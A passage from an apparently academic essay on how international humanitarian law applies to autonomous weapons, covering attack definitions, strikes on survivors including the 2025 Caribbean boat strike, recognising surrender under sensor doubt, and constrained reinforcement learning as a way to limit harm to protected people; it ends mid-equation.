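Proportionality fits the scheme less easily because the same physical events can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the attacker had reason to expect. An attack that kills ten civilians may be lawful if nobody could have foreseen their deaths. If the commander expected an attack to kill far too many civilians, it is unlawful even if they had all left. If the state includes that expectation, proportionality becomes a safety property: the attacker never launches or continues an attack when the expected harm is excessive. Article 41 needs similar treatment because it depends on what the attacker recognised or should have recognised.

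### Where one attack ends and the next begins

Most of these rules apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. This definition is enough for a rifle shot but is ambiguous for an autonomous weapon. If a soldier activates the weapon at 10:00 and it strikes at 10:30 and 11:30, the strikes could count as one attack or two, and each attack could begin at activation or when the weapon strikes.

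According to the ICRC, each time the system selects and engages a specific person or object counts as an attack, and the attack begins when a human activates the system. The ICRC reasons that the law requires humans to make the legal assessments, and that they no longer choose the targets after activation. It finds support in the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, which apply several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

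It acknowledges that others disagree. One could treat everything after activation as a single attack, or say that an attack begins only when something triggers a strike. States have yet to settle how far in advance the required evaluations may be made, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study also identifies a deeper disagreement over whether IHL regulates only the effects of military action or also requires human judgement in the process. A state that thinks IHL regulates only effects has less reason to say that an attack starts at activation, because on that view what matters is who is on the road when the weapon fires.

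In the convoy case, if the whole mission is one attack, a commander might argue that one verification at ten o'clock covers both strikes. If each attack begins at the trigger, verification is due when the information is freshest, but no human is involved at that point. Under the ICRC's reading, every strike must be lawful and a human must make the assessment in advance, which is demanding because the user has to foresee all the possible strikes. Oddly, whether an attack began at ten then depends on whether a strike follows later. That seems acceptable, because this reading rules out the argument that one check covers everything. Precautions continue after activation in any case, since the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough and that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack persists.

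A related dispute is over how to assess military advantage. The United States and ten other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that attackers should assess the advantage from an attack "as a whole" and not from its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts some grouping but insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Its example is a set of autonomous weapons sent against separate radars as part of an assault on one air-defence system. The value of each strike then includes its contribution to defeating the system. Strikes that are not connected in this way must be justified separately.

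Suppose four trucks are carrying ammunition to a besieged garrison, which can hold out if even one gets through. Each strike on a truck is expected to injure two civilians. The law sets no numerical limit, but assume that more than twelve injured civilians would be excessive for stopping all four trucks. The first strike looks excessive on its own, because it is expected to injure two people and achieves almost nothing unless the other trucks are destroyed too. If the four strikes are judged as a single attack, the expected total is eight injured, so the attack may go ahead.

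Three strikes later, six civilians are injured and ten villagers have gathered around the last truck. On the whole-attack view, the final strike would bring the total to sixteen injuries, so the attack must stop. But a planner that counts only future harm compares ten injuries with the entire military gain, which now depends on the final strike, and proceeds. It has used the whole-attack view to justify the early strikes and the single-strike view to justify the last one, and so accepts more harm than either view would allow if applied consistently. The planner can avoid this only if its state includes the harm already done.

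The dispute over how broadly to define an attack affects only the weighing of incidental harm. Under any definition, the system may not target a soldier who surrenders partway through the attack.

### Strikes that hit survivors and rescuers

No rule forbids hitting the same place twice. If a strike leaves a tank able to fire, a further strike on the tank may be lawful, depending on who is there by then. Aiming at the wounded, medics or civilians who have come to help is forbidden outright. If the attacker is aiming at the tank and the rescuers are merely close to it, the rules on proportionality and precautions apply, and the rescuers' presence is foreseeable. An attacker who delays the second strike to catch the rescuers has made them the object of attack, even if there is also a military target in the same place.

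In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder through short-range drone attacks around the city of Kherson. Drones sometimes struck ambulances that were trying to reach people wounded in earlier attacks, and some of the wounded died because they did not get to a hospital in time. In October 2025 the Commission reported that the attacks extended over more than 300 kilometres across three provinces, with ambulances and fire crews among the targets. Russia denies targeting civilians and has not cooperated with the inquiry.

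Human pilots flew these drones, and the live video they watched was important evidence that they knew whom they were hitting. If an autonomous weapon struck the same ambulance, there would be no pilot, so an investigator would have to ask what the weapon's users knew about the target profile and what they could have foreseen when they activated the weapon.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

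On 2 September 2025 US special operations forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean carrying eleven men whom the US government accused of smuggling drugs. Humans ordered every strike, but the case raises the same problem as the convoy. A strike left survivors, the attacker still wanted to destroy something beside them, and there was time to think.

The first strike killed nine of the eleven men on the boat. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that the other two climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. About 45 minutes later, after consulting his legal adviser, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike, which killed both men. Two more missiles sank the wreckage. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* puts the time between the first and second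 strikes at 41 minutes.

Accounts of what the men were doing have changed. According to Just Security, early reports described them as clinging to the wreckage, and a later version described them as on board and communicating with other cartel boats. Some members of Congress who watched the video then described two shirtless men on a capsized piece of hull. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who also saw it, told reporters that the men were trying to turn the boat over "so they could stay in the fight", according to Michigan Public (2025).

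IHL applies only if there is an armed conflict. The Trump administration says that the United States is in one with the drug cartels. Just Security's Q&A disputes this, arguing that the cartels are not organised armed groups engaged in intense, protracted violence against the United States. If that is right, IHL did not apply, and both strikes were unlawful killings under human rights law and murder under US law. The second strike could not then be a war crime, because war crimes require an armed conflict. The rest of the legal argument assumes, for the sake of discussion, that there was one.

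The main defence is that the target was the boat and its cocaine, not the men. Bradley reportedly explained that the wreck was still afloat and held drugs. Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that the White House described the follow-up strike as "in self-defense" to ensure the boat's destruction. This defence relies on a classified Justice Department opinion. Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, reports that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful targets because they earn money for the cartels.

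Most international lawyers reject the idea that an object becomes a military target by producing revenue for a war, though the United States has held it for decades. Critics add that the cartels' profits were not funding a war against anyone. If the cocaine was nevertheless a lawful target, the survivors become incidental harm, and it matters whether their deaths count in the proportionality assessment. The ICRC's reading weighs two lives against whatever cocaine another smuggler might have recovered, while the US manual generally gives shipwrecked fighters no weight. Even so, the manual requires feasible precautions. Just Security's backgrounder suggests several, including dropping a raft and letting the men get clear before striking again. With about 40 minutes available and no reported danger to US forces, it is hard to see why none of them was feasible.

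Explanatory text to the San Remo Manual, quoted in the backgrounder, says that shipwrecked people lose protection only if they actually resume hostile acts, even if they may be fit to fight again. This counts against another defence, that the men could have drifted to safety, been picked up and gone back to trafficking, which could be said of almost any sailor in the water. In the *Peleus* case after the Second World War, a court rejected a U-boat commander's claim that he could attack survivors because they might signal to others. Even on Cotton's account, trying to right a wrecked boat with no working engine is not an obvious hostile act.

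A US official told Turse that Bradley did not regard the waving as a "two-arm surrender". That is the wrong test, because a man who is helpless in the sea does not also have to surrender to be protected. The US manual gives this situation as an example of a clearly illegal order: "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". If the reported facts are right, the case against the second strike is much the stronger one.

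Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* also examines an allegation of denial of quarter, based on reports by The Washington Post and CNN that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a verbal order to "kill everyone". After Bradley briefed Congress, lawmakers from both parties said he had denied receiving any such order.

Official inquiries have established less than the press has. In December 2025 the Republican chairs of both armed services committees said they were satisfied. NOTUS's *Senate Armed Services Chair Says 'No Evidence of War Crimes'* quotes one of them, Senator Roger Wicker, while Democrats who had seen the same material said it showed clear wrongdoing. The Pentagon's inspector general opened a review in May 2026, but the Associated Press reports that it covers whether the military followed its own targeting process, not whether the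 strikes were legal. In August, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026), a Pentagon report on civilian casualties counted no civilians killed in any of the boat strikes.

After the Democrats won the House in November 2026, Adam Smith, who is due to chair its armed services committee, promised to investigate (Raw Story, *'Ugly fight' looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth's deadly secret war*, 2026). The campaign goes on. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports a strike on 30 November. No court or official inquiry appears to have published a reasoned finding on whether the second strike was lawful.

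### Six legal requirements

A constraint meant to protect people throughout a mission has to meet six requirements.

(a) **The system may not aim at a protected person, however much the mission would benefit.** This follows from Article 41 of Protocol I, the corresponding customary rule, Common Article 3, and Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded "in all circumstances". For civilians, the source is Article 51 of Protocol I. Proportionality permits some incidental harm, but never an attack aimed at a protected person.

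(b) **The law protects each person.** Article 41 protects "a person", and Article 51 protects individual civilians as well as the civilian population. Sparing ninety-nine wounded soldiers therefore does not make it lawful to attack the hundredth.

(c) **The test is what the attacker should have recognised.** Article 41 sets this standard for people hors de combat. Article 57 adds a duty to verify the target, and Article 50 requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt. So a poor sensor or a decision not to look is no excuse if a better look was feasible.

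(d) **Protection follows changes of status.** Articles 8 and 41 tie protection to a person's current condition and conduct, and Article 51 does the same for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's commentary on the Second Geneva Convention adds that attackers must be ready to stop at any moment.

(e) **The steps must come in the right order.** Article 57 of Protocol I sets the general sequence of verifying targets, giving warnings and calling off attacks. Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention adds a warning to medical units, and Article 65 of Protocol I adds one to civil defence workers. Article 42 of the Protocol adds a chance to surrender for aircrew who have parachuted into enemy territory.

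(f) **Duties to act.** Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention and Article 18 of the Second require the parties to search for and collect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked without delay, and Common Article 3 requires their collection and care in civil wars. Holding fire is not enough to fulfil these duties. At a minimum, the system's users must not let it obstruct the search, and they must use its observations when these could help someone reach the wounded.

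## Recognising protected people under doubt

Under Article 41 of Protocol I, the test is whether an attacker should have recognised that a person was hors de combat, which depends on what the attacker could know. If a wounded man passes out behind a wall with his rifle resting on top, an attacker who fires at him may have done nothing unlawful, because nobody watching could have known. A constraint on a machine must likewise depend on the information available to it. A machine can only estimate a person's status from camera images and other sensor readings, so "Never strike a person who is hors de combat" cannot serve as an instruction.

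### Status estimates and belief

A Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows the current state. When it does not, engineers use a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds observations and the probability of getting each observation in each state. The agent then keeps a belief, which in this field means only a probability for every state that might be the true one. After each action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the belief:

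$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here *b(s)* is the old probability of state *s*, *T* is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s′*, and *O* is the probability of the observation if *s′* is the true state. The sum predicts how the state has changed since the last observation, and *O* corrects that prediction with the new sensor reading. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

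Because a strike wounds people, the prediction step should raise the probability that a given soldier on the convoy's road is hors de combat as soon as the missile lands, before the camera can see through the smoke. The belief also retains information from earlier observations. The soldier who surrendered and then disappeared behind a truck keeps a high probability of being protected, as long as the model's states record surrenders.

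A protective rule can then limit the estimate, which the system has, instead of the true status, which it lacks. The system may strike at person *i* only if

$$\Pr(\text{person } i \text{ is protected} \mid \text{everything observed so far}) \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small number that someone has to choose.

This limit does not satisfy Article 41 on its own. A system with a dirty lens, or with a model that assumes soldiers almost never surrender, will compute low probabilities and stay within the limit while striking people whom a competent attacker would have recognised as protected. The word "should" in the article refers to what a reasonable attacker would have estimated after every feasible look. The constraint must therefore also require the system to look again whenever another look is feasible and could change the answer, because otherwise an agent with a deadline has a reason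 not to look.

### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the protected people it sees and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The system treats anyone the detector does not flag as cleared for attack. Before the first strike, 10% of the people in view are protected. The strike leaves many wounded and draws in people who help them, and the share rises to 60%. For every 1,000 people in view, the numbers are:

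| | Before the first strike | After the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people | 100 | 600 |
| Protected people the detector clears by mistake | 5 | 30 |
| Other people the detector clears | 810 | 360 |
| Chance that a cleared person is protected | 5 in 815, or 0.6% | 30 in 390, or 7.7% |

The detector's accuracy has not changed, but a person it clears is now more than twelve times as likely to be protected. If the designers had set ε at 1%, a single all-clear would no longer be enough to permit firing. A system that still assumed the old share of 10% would compute the probability as 0.6% and keep firing after a single all-clear, and its logs would show full compliance.

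The wounded man faces a 5% chance of not being recognised as protected in either scene, whatever the share of protected people. Because the law protects each person individually, that figure matters as much as the one in the last row.

A second look may reduce the risk of mistaking a protected person for a target. If the errors in the two looks are independent, the chance that a person the detector hasn't flagged as protected is in fact protected falls from 7.7% after one look to 0.5% after two. But if the detector missed him because of smoke, or because he was lying in a position missing from its training data, a second look through the same camera will probably repeat the mistake and barely reduce that chance. A look from a different angle or with a different sensor is more useful than another frame from the same camera.

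Real detectors would probably also get worse after a strike. The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get treatment. A system trained on images of healthy soldiers could classify that movement as an advance.

### How errors add up

Now take a much better detector, which misses only 1% of protected people, and suppose that the system encounters 50 of them over its missions. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

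$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

or 39%. To bring that down to 1%, the detector could miss no more than about 0.02% of protected people, or one in 5,000.

Misses are often not independent, because one cause, such as fog or an unfamiliar uniform, can affect many encounters. In the extreme case, the detector misses all 50 people if a single fault occurs and none otherwise. The chance of any miss is then only 1%, but the result would be a massacre of all 50. The expected number of misses is 0.5 whether the misses are independent or all share one cause, so a limit on the average would not distinguish the two cases.

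By the same arithmetic, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that such a detector's miss rate is below 1% needs about 300 independent trials with no misses. For a miss rate below 0.02%, the tester needs about 15,000. The trials also have to resemble the battlefield, because a detector that finds every volunteer standing upright in daylight may still miss a man crawling through smoke.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

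IHL sets no figure for ε, but Article 50 of Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every attack on a person, because some doubt always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The ICRC likewise calls for assessing whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

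No such presumption covers surrender. The Lieber Institute's article on surrendering to drones says that a person who surrenders must make this clear, and that his enemy need not presume surrender otherwise. So doubt about whether a man is a soldier counts in his favour, but doubt about whether a known soldier is surrendering does not, unless the attacker should have resolved it. A single value of ε for everybody cannot reproduce this difference. It can only be stricter than the law in some cases, which is acceptable because IHL never obliges anyone to strike.

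Whether an attacker should have recognised a protected person also depends on what the attacker could know. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, because he had reason to expect a Soviet advance that never came. Lawyers draw from this case the "Rendulic Rule", that a commander's decision should be judged on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, applies the rule to wounded soldiers. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, so they must spare many people whom a pilot could not be expected to recognise as wounded. Wood writes that a fast aircraft repeatedly strafing the same positions has "virtually no ability" to find out whether its earlier passes left wounded.

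The pilot does know, though, that his first pass wounded people, which puts him in the right-hand column of the table. That may not be enough to trigger Article 41, because the article protects a person who should be recognised as hors de combat, and a percentage doesn't identify that person. But it does bear on the precautions he must take before the next pass. A weapon that can watch the road between strikes is in a situation much more like the infantryman's than the pilot's.

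Wood also addresses error rates that the user knows in advance. He imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians. It recognises uniforms reliably but weapons less so, and mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the user is attacking the command centre, that the mistaken shootings are incidental harm, and that the law may even require using the drone because fewer civilians die.

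The comparison with the bomb is hard to dismiss if those are the only two options, but on the ICRC's view each selection of a specific person is a separate attack, so the duty to verify and the rule on doubt apply to the cleaner with the mop individually. Wood's approach has another problem. If a known error rate is treated as incidental harm, a valuable enough target can justify a high rate, and a prohibition meant to be absolute comes to depend on weighing harm against military advantage. He accepts much the same for soldiers who are hors de combat, writing that military necessity and proportionality will decide where a weapon that recognises them poorly may be used. Under the US reading of proportionality, harm to those soldiers would generally not count.

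### The dispute over recognising surrender

Sparrow (2015), a philosopher writing about ethics rather than law, argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is especially hard for a machine to recognise. He grants that a machine may well find enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it must also work out what the soldiers are doing, such as whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

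This part of his case is dated. In 2015 he could write that reliable real-time object recognition from a moving machine was beyond the best computer vision. Machine vision now guides drones to their targets in Ukraine, and general-purpose AI models can describe what people in a photograph are doing. How well a small computer on a weapon can do this from above, through smoke, should be measured rather than argued about.

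The other part concerns intentions. According to Sparrow, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and intends the enemy to perceive this. He also intends to make his intention so plain that missing it would be negligent. Surrender is like a promise in that making the sign changes the person's status. Since the signs differ between countries and kinds of unit, Sparrow thinks the machine has to read the intention behind them, a skill that humans evolved over a long time.

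The ICRC's 2026 paper makes a similar argument from context. It compares a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could look alike in sensor data. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess such situations, and finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

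Wood replies that the law requires less than this. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker need not guess at hidden intentions. The recognised signs are outward acts, such as laying down arms, raising hands or showing a white flag, and they come with conduct that leaves the person unable to fight. Machines can learn such patterns. In 2021, Wood and Umbrello argued that heavily outmatched soldiers may be hors de combat without giving any sign. Wood now calls the reading of Article 41 behind that argument "arguably incorrect", because a person who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. If he is right, a machine has one fewer category of protected people to recognise.

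Wood is more convincing on mind-reading, because a test based on what a reasonable opponent could discern does not require access to anyone's thoughts. But he gives little attention to the fact that no treaty lists the signs of surrender, and that a white flag means different things to different armies. His evidence that machines already recognise surrender is thin. He cites reports of claims that some South Korean sentry guns demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it, but he gives no error rates. His reply also does little for unconscious people, who cannot signal anything. For them he relies on better sensors in future and on a lower standard for attackers who see poorly.

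The ICRC's claim that only humans can judge context is about performance, so tests could disprove it. Its other argument, that the user must assess every strike before anyone knows who will be struck, does not depend on how well the machine performs. A system that very rarely failed to recognise protected people would give the user reason to be confident about strikes in general, but no knowledge of any particular person.

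Sparrow distinguishes three standards for how well a machine must recognise protected people: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of a human who makes every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. He does not choose between them, but he thinks a case can be made for near-perfection because a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all and machine performance has no obvious upper limit. The word "should" in Article 41 best fits the standard of every reasonable effort. The actual record of soldiers is too low a standard because it includes those who did not bother to check.

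Sparrow also considers several ways around the problem. A machine could ask a human for permission, but if it asks only when it is unsure, the human never hears about the people it confidently mistakes for lawful targets. It could attack only soldiers who are firing, but soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which is lawful. He is more hopeful about limiting the weapons to settings where the signs of surrender are distinctive. Tank crews, for example, surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. Such a limit would keep the weapons away from infantry, whose surrender is the hardest to recognise.

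### When blindness to surrender becomes denial of quarter

The ICRC defines denying quarter as refusing to spare anyone, including people who are plainly defenceless or who clearly want to surrender. Article 40 of Protocol I forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, and conducting hostilities on that basis. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Why "Take No Survivors" Orders Are Prohibited Under International Humanitarian Law* explains that, because of the last prohibition, a force can break the rule without an explicit order.

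The argument about autonomous weapons rests on that last part. A weapon that cannot detect surrender or incapacity will strike a surrendering soldier who fits its target profile like any other. A single weapon used once may never encounter such a person, but a large number released over a losing unit will encounter many, and the people who release them know this. For the soldiers under attack, the result is the same as if a commander had ordered that none of them should live.

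One objection is that Article 40 is about policy. Users who would be glad to take prisoners are not fighting "on the basis" that there will be none, and artillery cannot recognise surrender either. This objection has some force when such a weapon is only one part of an attack and soldiers can still surrender to the infantry behind it, but much less when the attack relies entirely on these weapons and their users can foresee that they will keep striking until nobody is left. The ICRC's warning that such use "may" violate Article 40 allows for both cases. Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar whom the ICRC cites, takes the stricter view that an army breaks the rule if it fields autonomous weapons that cannot recognise the people they must spare.

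Wood concedes in a note that Article 40 rules out a weapon that would guarantee the death of all enemy combatants, and that every autonomous weapon therefore arguably needs at least minimal means of recognising people who are hors de combat. He makes an exception for weapons used in single strikes, which cannot go on to kill the people they have wounded. The exception does not cover the system over the convoy. It also becomes doubtful if twenty single-use drones arrive one after another, since the fifth can kill a man whom the fourth has wounded.

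It also does not cover the drone in his example. He expects that drone to recognise the soldiers in the command centre by their combat dress and kill them all, but a soldier who has dropped his pistol and put up his hands is still wearing combat dress.

### Feigned surrender

Article 37 of Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Its examples include feigning surrender, pretending to be incapacitated by wounds and posing as a civilian. Camouflage, decoys and misinformation are lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for a legal protection. By this test, a cloak that hides a soldier's body heat from a drone is an ordinary ruse, but a rifleman abuses the emblem if he wears a red cross visible only to infrared cameras so that a machine will spare him.

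Perfidy makes recognition harder because soldiers can signal surrender without intending it. Sparrow writes that if a machine always held its fire when soldiers raised their hands, they would raise them whenever it appeared and return to the fight when it had left. The machine might detect the deception if they started shooting straight away. But before attacking the same unit the next time it surrendered, the machine would have to determine with high confidence that the first surrender was fake and that the soldiers were pretending again.

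Surrender to a machine also creates cases that only look like perfidy. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrender to a machine may take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner. Their enemy might then conclude that all surrenders to machines are tricks, which he says would be disastrous.

If designers responded by requiring strong evidence that a surrender is genuine before the system holds fire, they would put the risk on the wrong people. When a fake surrender deceives an unmanned weapon, the owner loses a machine or an opportunity, but when the weapon rejects a genuine one, it kills someone who has given up. Soldiers spared by mistake may kill others later, but they become lawful targets again as soon as they resume hostile acts.

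Armies under pressure may still resolve doubt in favour of attack. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine has changed its drone-training protocols to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, partly in response to Russian violations. This change raises ε.

### Signs that a machine can read

If machines struggle to recognise gestures, people could carry a "surrender beacon", a device Sparrow considers that would send a signal on a frequency, both agreed internationally. He finds it plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but less plausible for every infantryman. He calls it wildly implausible that insurgents would have the resources for it.

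Beacons would free machines from having to recognise other signs only if states also changed the law so that soldiers remained targets until they switched one on. A soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could then not surrender to a machine. Under existing law, a beacon can only be extra evidence that someone is protected, and the lack of a signal is weak evidence that they are not. For example, if 60% of the people on a road are protected and 30% of those have a working beacon switched on, a person without a signal still has a 51% chance of being protected.

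Under existing law, signs for medical services help an attacker recognise a protected status that exists with or without them. Annex I to Protocol I provides for flashing blue lights, radio signals and radar codes to identify medical aircraft, and lets medical services make the emblem from materials that technical sensors can detect.

The ICRC's digital emblem project applies the idea to computer networks. Its 2022 proposal describes a digital marker that hospitals and humanitarian organisations could attach to their servers and data, so that military hackers would know to leave them alone. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems. The marker would not identify a wounded man on a road, but the proposal addresses a problem that any beacon would share, which is how to let an attacker check that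 a sign is authentic without warning its owner of the coming attack.

Ukraine has developed a surrender procedure that requires no new equipment for the soldier. Its "I Want to Live" programme, which the Lieber Institute described in February 2023, lets a Russian soldier arrange a meeting place through a hotline or chatbot. When a drone arrives, he faces it with both hands raised. The operator moves the drone up and down to confirm, and the soldier then follows it to Ukrainian troops. This exchange does more to remove doubt than a better camera would, because the soldier and the operator have to respond to each other. In mathematical models of belief, a demand that the person can answer is an action taken to produce an informative observation.

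### Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

By the time of that article, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had counted 1.2 million inquiries to the programme and had released a video confirming at least one surrender. Larger cases have followed. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, summarises a West Point essay by General Mingus and Lieutenant Colonel Harris about an operation near Kharkiv in which Russian troops surrendered to machines while no Ukrainian soldier was in the engagement zone.

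In the autumn of 2026, Kyiv said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used ground robots dropped more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that operators controlled the robots from distant command centres. The video of the prisoners shows human captors, and some of the prisoners say they had run out of food, so it is unclear how many surrendered to a robot. CNN could not verify the video or the number.

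The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti claims in *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) that a Russian drone guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions so that he could surrender.

These cases show that soldiers can make themselves understood through a drone's camera, at least when the operator wants to understand them. They are not evidence that a machine can recognise surrender by itself, because human operators interpreted the signs in the Ukrainian programme and controlled the robots in the autumn operation. None of the reports describes software recognising a surrender.

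Surrender takes time. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security sector governance, divides it into attempted, processing and completed phases, with different limits on force in each. A soldier following a drone across open ground is in the middle phase, and other weapons may detect only an enemy soldier walking towards their side's lines. The Lieber Institute's article raises the question of how the drone's unit would mark him as hors de combat for the rest of its own side. If the weapons are autonomous, every system that could strike him has to receive the first system's estimate of his status before he comes into view.

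Attacks without any soldiers are also getting bigger. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault made entirely by ground robots, which Russian drones defeated. If a defender had tried to surrender during that assault, no human attacker would have been there to see it.

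## Constrained reinforcement learning: protection as a limit on expected harm

A threshold such as ε applies to one strike at one person. Constrained reinforcement learning instead limits the harm an agent does over whole missions, and the agent takes the limit into account while it learns to plan. The system over the convoy had no such limit in its planning, so it could begin with a strike that left it no lawful way to finish.

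Training normally takes place in a simulator. The agent runs many missions, and after each batch a program adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning also records a cost at each step, which here is 1 when the agent strikes a simulated person it should have recognised as protected, and 0 otherwise. The simulator holds everyone's true status and what the agent's sensors could have shown, so it can assign this cost even if the agent's own detector missed the person.

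### A limit on the average

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, and the standard text on it is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

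When the number of states is finite and the designers know the transition probabilities, the problem reduces to a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The limit applies only to average harm, so the harm in a single mission can exceed *d* by any amount.

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 6 and never strikes a protected person, while policy B earns 10 but strikes an average of 0.5 protected persons per mission. With *d* = 0.1, only B exceeds the limit. The best solution is to choose randomly before each mission, with a 20% chance of selecting B. Expected violations are then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly the limit, and the expected reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8.

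Over 100 missions, A runs about 80 times and harms nobody, while B runs about 20 times and strikes about ten protected persons. The lottery is the correct solution to the problem as the designers wrote it, not a failure of training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) describe the same weakness in general terms in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, noting that limits on averages allow optimal solutions that mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

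### From a limit to a price

Most training methods handle the limit by turning it into a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and adjusting the penalty as they go:

1. Start with some value of λ, often zero.
2. Train the policy for a while on the adjusted reward *r* − λ*c*, so that each violation costs λ points.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost *J_C*.
4. Replace λ with λ + α(*J_C* − *d*), where α is a small step size, or with zero if the result is negative. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.
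5. Repeat from step 2.

In the example, A is worth 6 whatever λ is, and B is worth 10 − 0.5λ, so the two are equal at λ = 8. Training pushes the agent towards B when λ is below 8 and towards A when it is above 8, so the multiplier settles or oscillates around 8. Raising *d* by 0.01 would let the agent earn another 0.08 points of reward, so at the optimum λ is also an exchange rate, with one protected person worth 8 points.

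A designer could skip the adjustment and fix the penalty at 10 per violation, but a large enough reward would then outweigh it. With the original rewards, B is worth 5 and the agent picks A. If the commander decides that the convoy matters more and triples every reward, A is worth 18 and B is worth 30 − 5 = 25. The agent then runs B in every mission, although B is just as dangerous to the wounded and the medics as before.

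An adjustable multiplier works better when the rewards change. It would rise to 24 and bring the agent back to running B one time in five, so the limit would still hold. But the agent still uses its whole allowance of violations to gain reward.

Fixed penalties are also hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for being outside a narrower safe area. The robot spent a great deal of time outside that area when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

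*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, in theory, the multiplier method finds the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data. In practice, the method responds late because λ is a running sum of past violations, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. When the policy changes, λ reacts slowly and then overshoots, so the policy repeatedly goes over the limit and back under it. Their method uses a technique from control engineering to estimate and cancel the disturbance, and it cuts violation rates by up to 74% on standard tests.

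Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to stay within the limit throughout training. At each update it considers only small changes to the policy, predicts the reward and cost of each from recent missions, and takes the most rewarding change whose predicted cost is within *d*. It recomputes the multiplier each time instead of carrying it over. If an update takes the policy so far over the limit that no small change would bring it back, the next update only reduces cost. In their experiments CPO stayed close to the limit, while the ordinary multiplier method usually ended within it but exceeded it during training.

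CPO's guarantee is weaker than it may sound. For an exact update that starts from a policy within the limit, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

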